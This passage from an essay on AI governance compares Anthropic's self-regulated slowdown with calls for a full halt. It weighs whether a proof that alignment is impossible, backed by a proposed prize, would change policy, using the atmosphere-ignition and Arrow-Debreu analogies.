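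This is a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company can slow down without waiting for an accident. But it is very different from the bans, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its progress is satisfactory and doesn't have to show anyone that alignment is solved. The laws Amodei proposes, such as required risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on self-improvement, also mainly govern how companies build AI. They make sense if careful work can make the risk small. If no amount of care is enough, they would mainly postpone the disaster, unless the audits led somebody to stop.

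Amodei rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable". Calling a halt infeasible is also an impossibility claim, and nobody has proved it. MIRI concedes that persuading governments will be hard but considers it the most viable path. The circle Yudkowsky describes can occur here too, because if every leader assumes the others will never agree to stop, none of them will ask.

### Would a proof of impossibility change anything?

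Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. The post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines that they had found the opposite. Governments could then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. The post argues that a clear proof that alignment is impossible would likewise create pressure to regulate AI, and proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for such a proof.

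A proof that no solution exists would make p zero and end disagreement about it. Going ahead would then be a mistake for any positive L. But when readers questioned whether such a proof could exist, the author said he meant a narrower result, that nobody can guarantee human control at every level of intelligence. He imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with that result.

One reader imagined the executive answering that the proof rests on assumptions that don't apply to the company's system. Another pointed out that a developer who was 99.9% sure would hardly be stopped by the lack of mathematical certainty. With L at 100 and G at 10, that developer would be right to go ahead if the confidence was justified. The same reader added that if everyone already insisted on a mathematical proof of safety before launching a superintelligence, the argument over policy would mostly be won,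 since nobody has such a proof. Those people would learn from an impossibility proof only that they would have to wait forever.

Another reader expected any impossibility proof to rule out only certain designs. Even a proof that narrow would at least let developers abandon a hopeless design early. A proof that safety cannot be guaranteed would also make it harder for a company to promise such a guarantee to lawmakers or customers.

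Several readers wanted the prize to reward a proof in either direction, and the author agreed. A proof that alignment is possible would encourage research and might show researchers where to look, but he worried that it could create a false sense of security in the short term. The judges would also have to define "alignment" and "AGI" precisely, which he expected to be harder than raising the money, though the definitions would be valuable even if nobody claimed the prize.

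People may also draw opposite lessons from the same theorem. One reader recalled how Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, supply can equal demand in every market at once. Because the conditions are extremely demanding, some people concluded that competitive equilibrium was no guide to economic policy. Others concluded that since competitive markets work so well in theory, real ones are probably good too. Similarly, if someone proves that alignment is impossible under demanding assumptions, campaigners may cite the result, while companies may point to the assumptions to argue that it doesn't apply to them.
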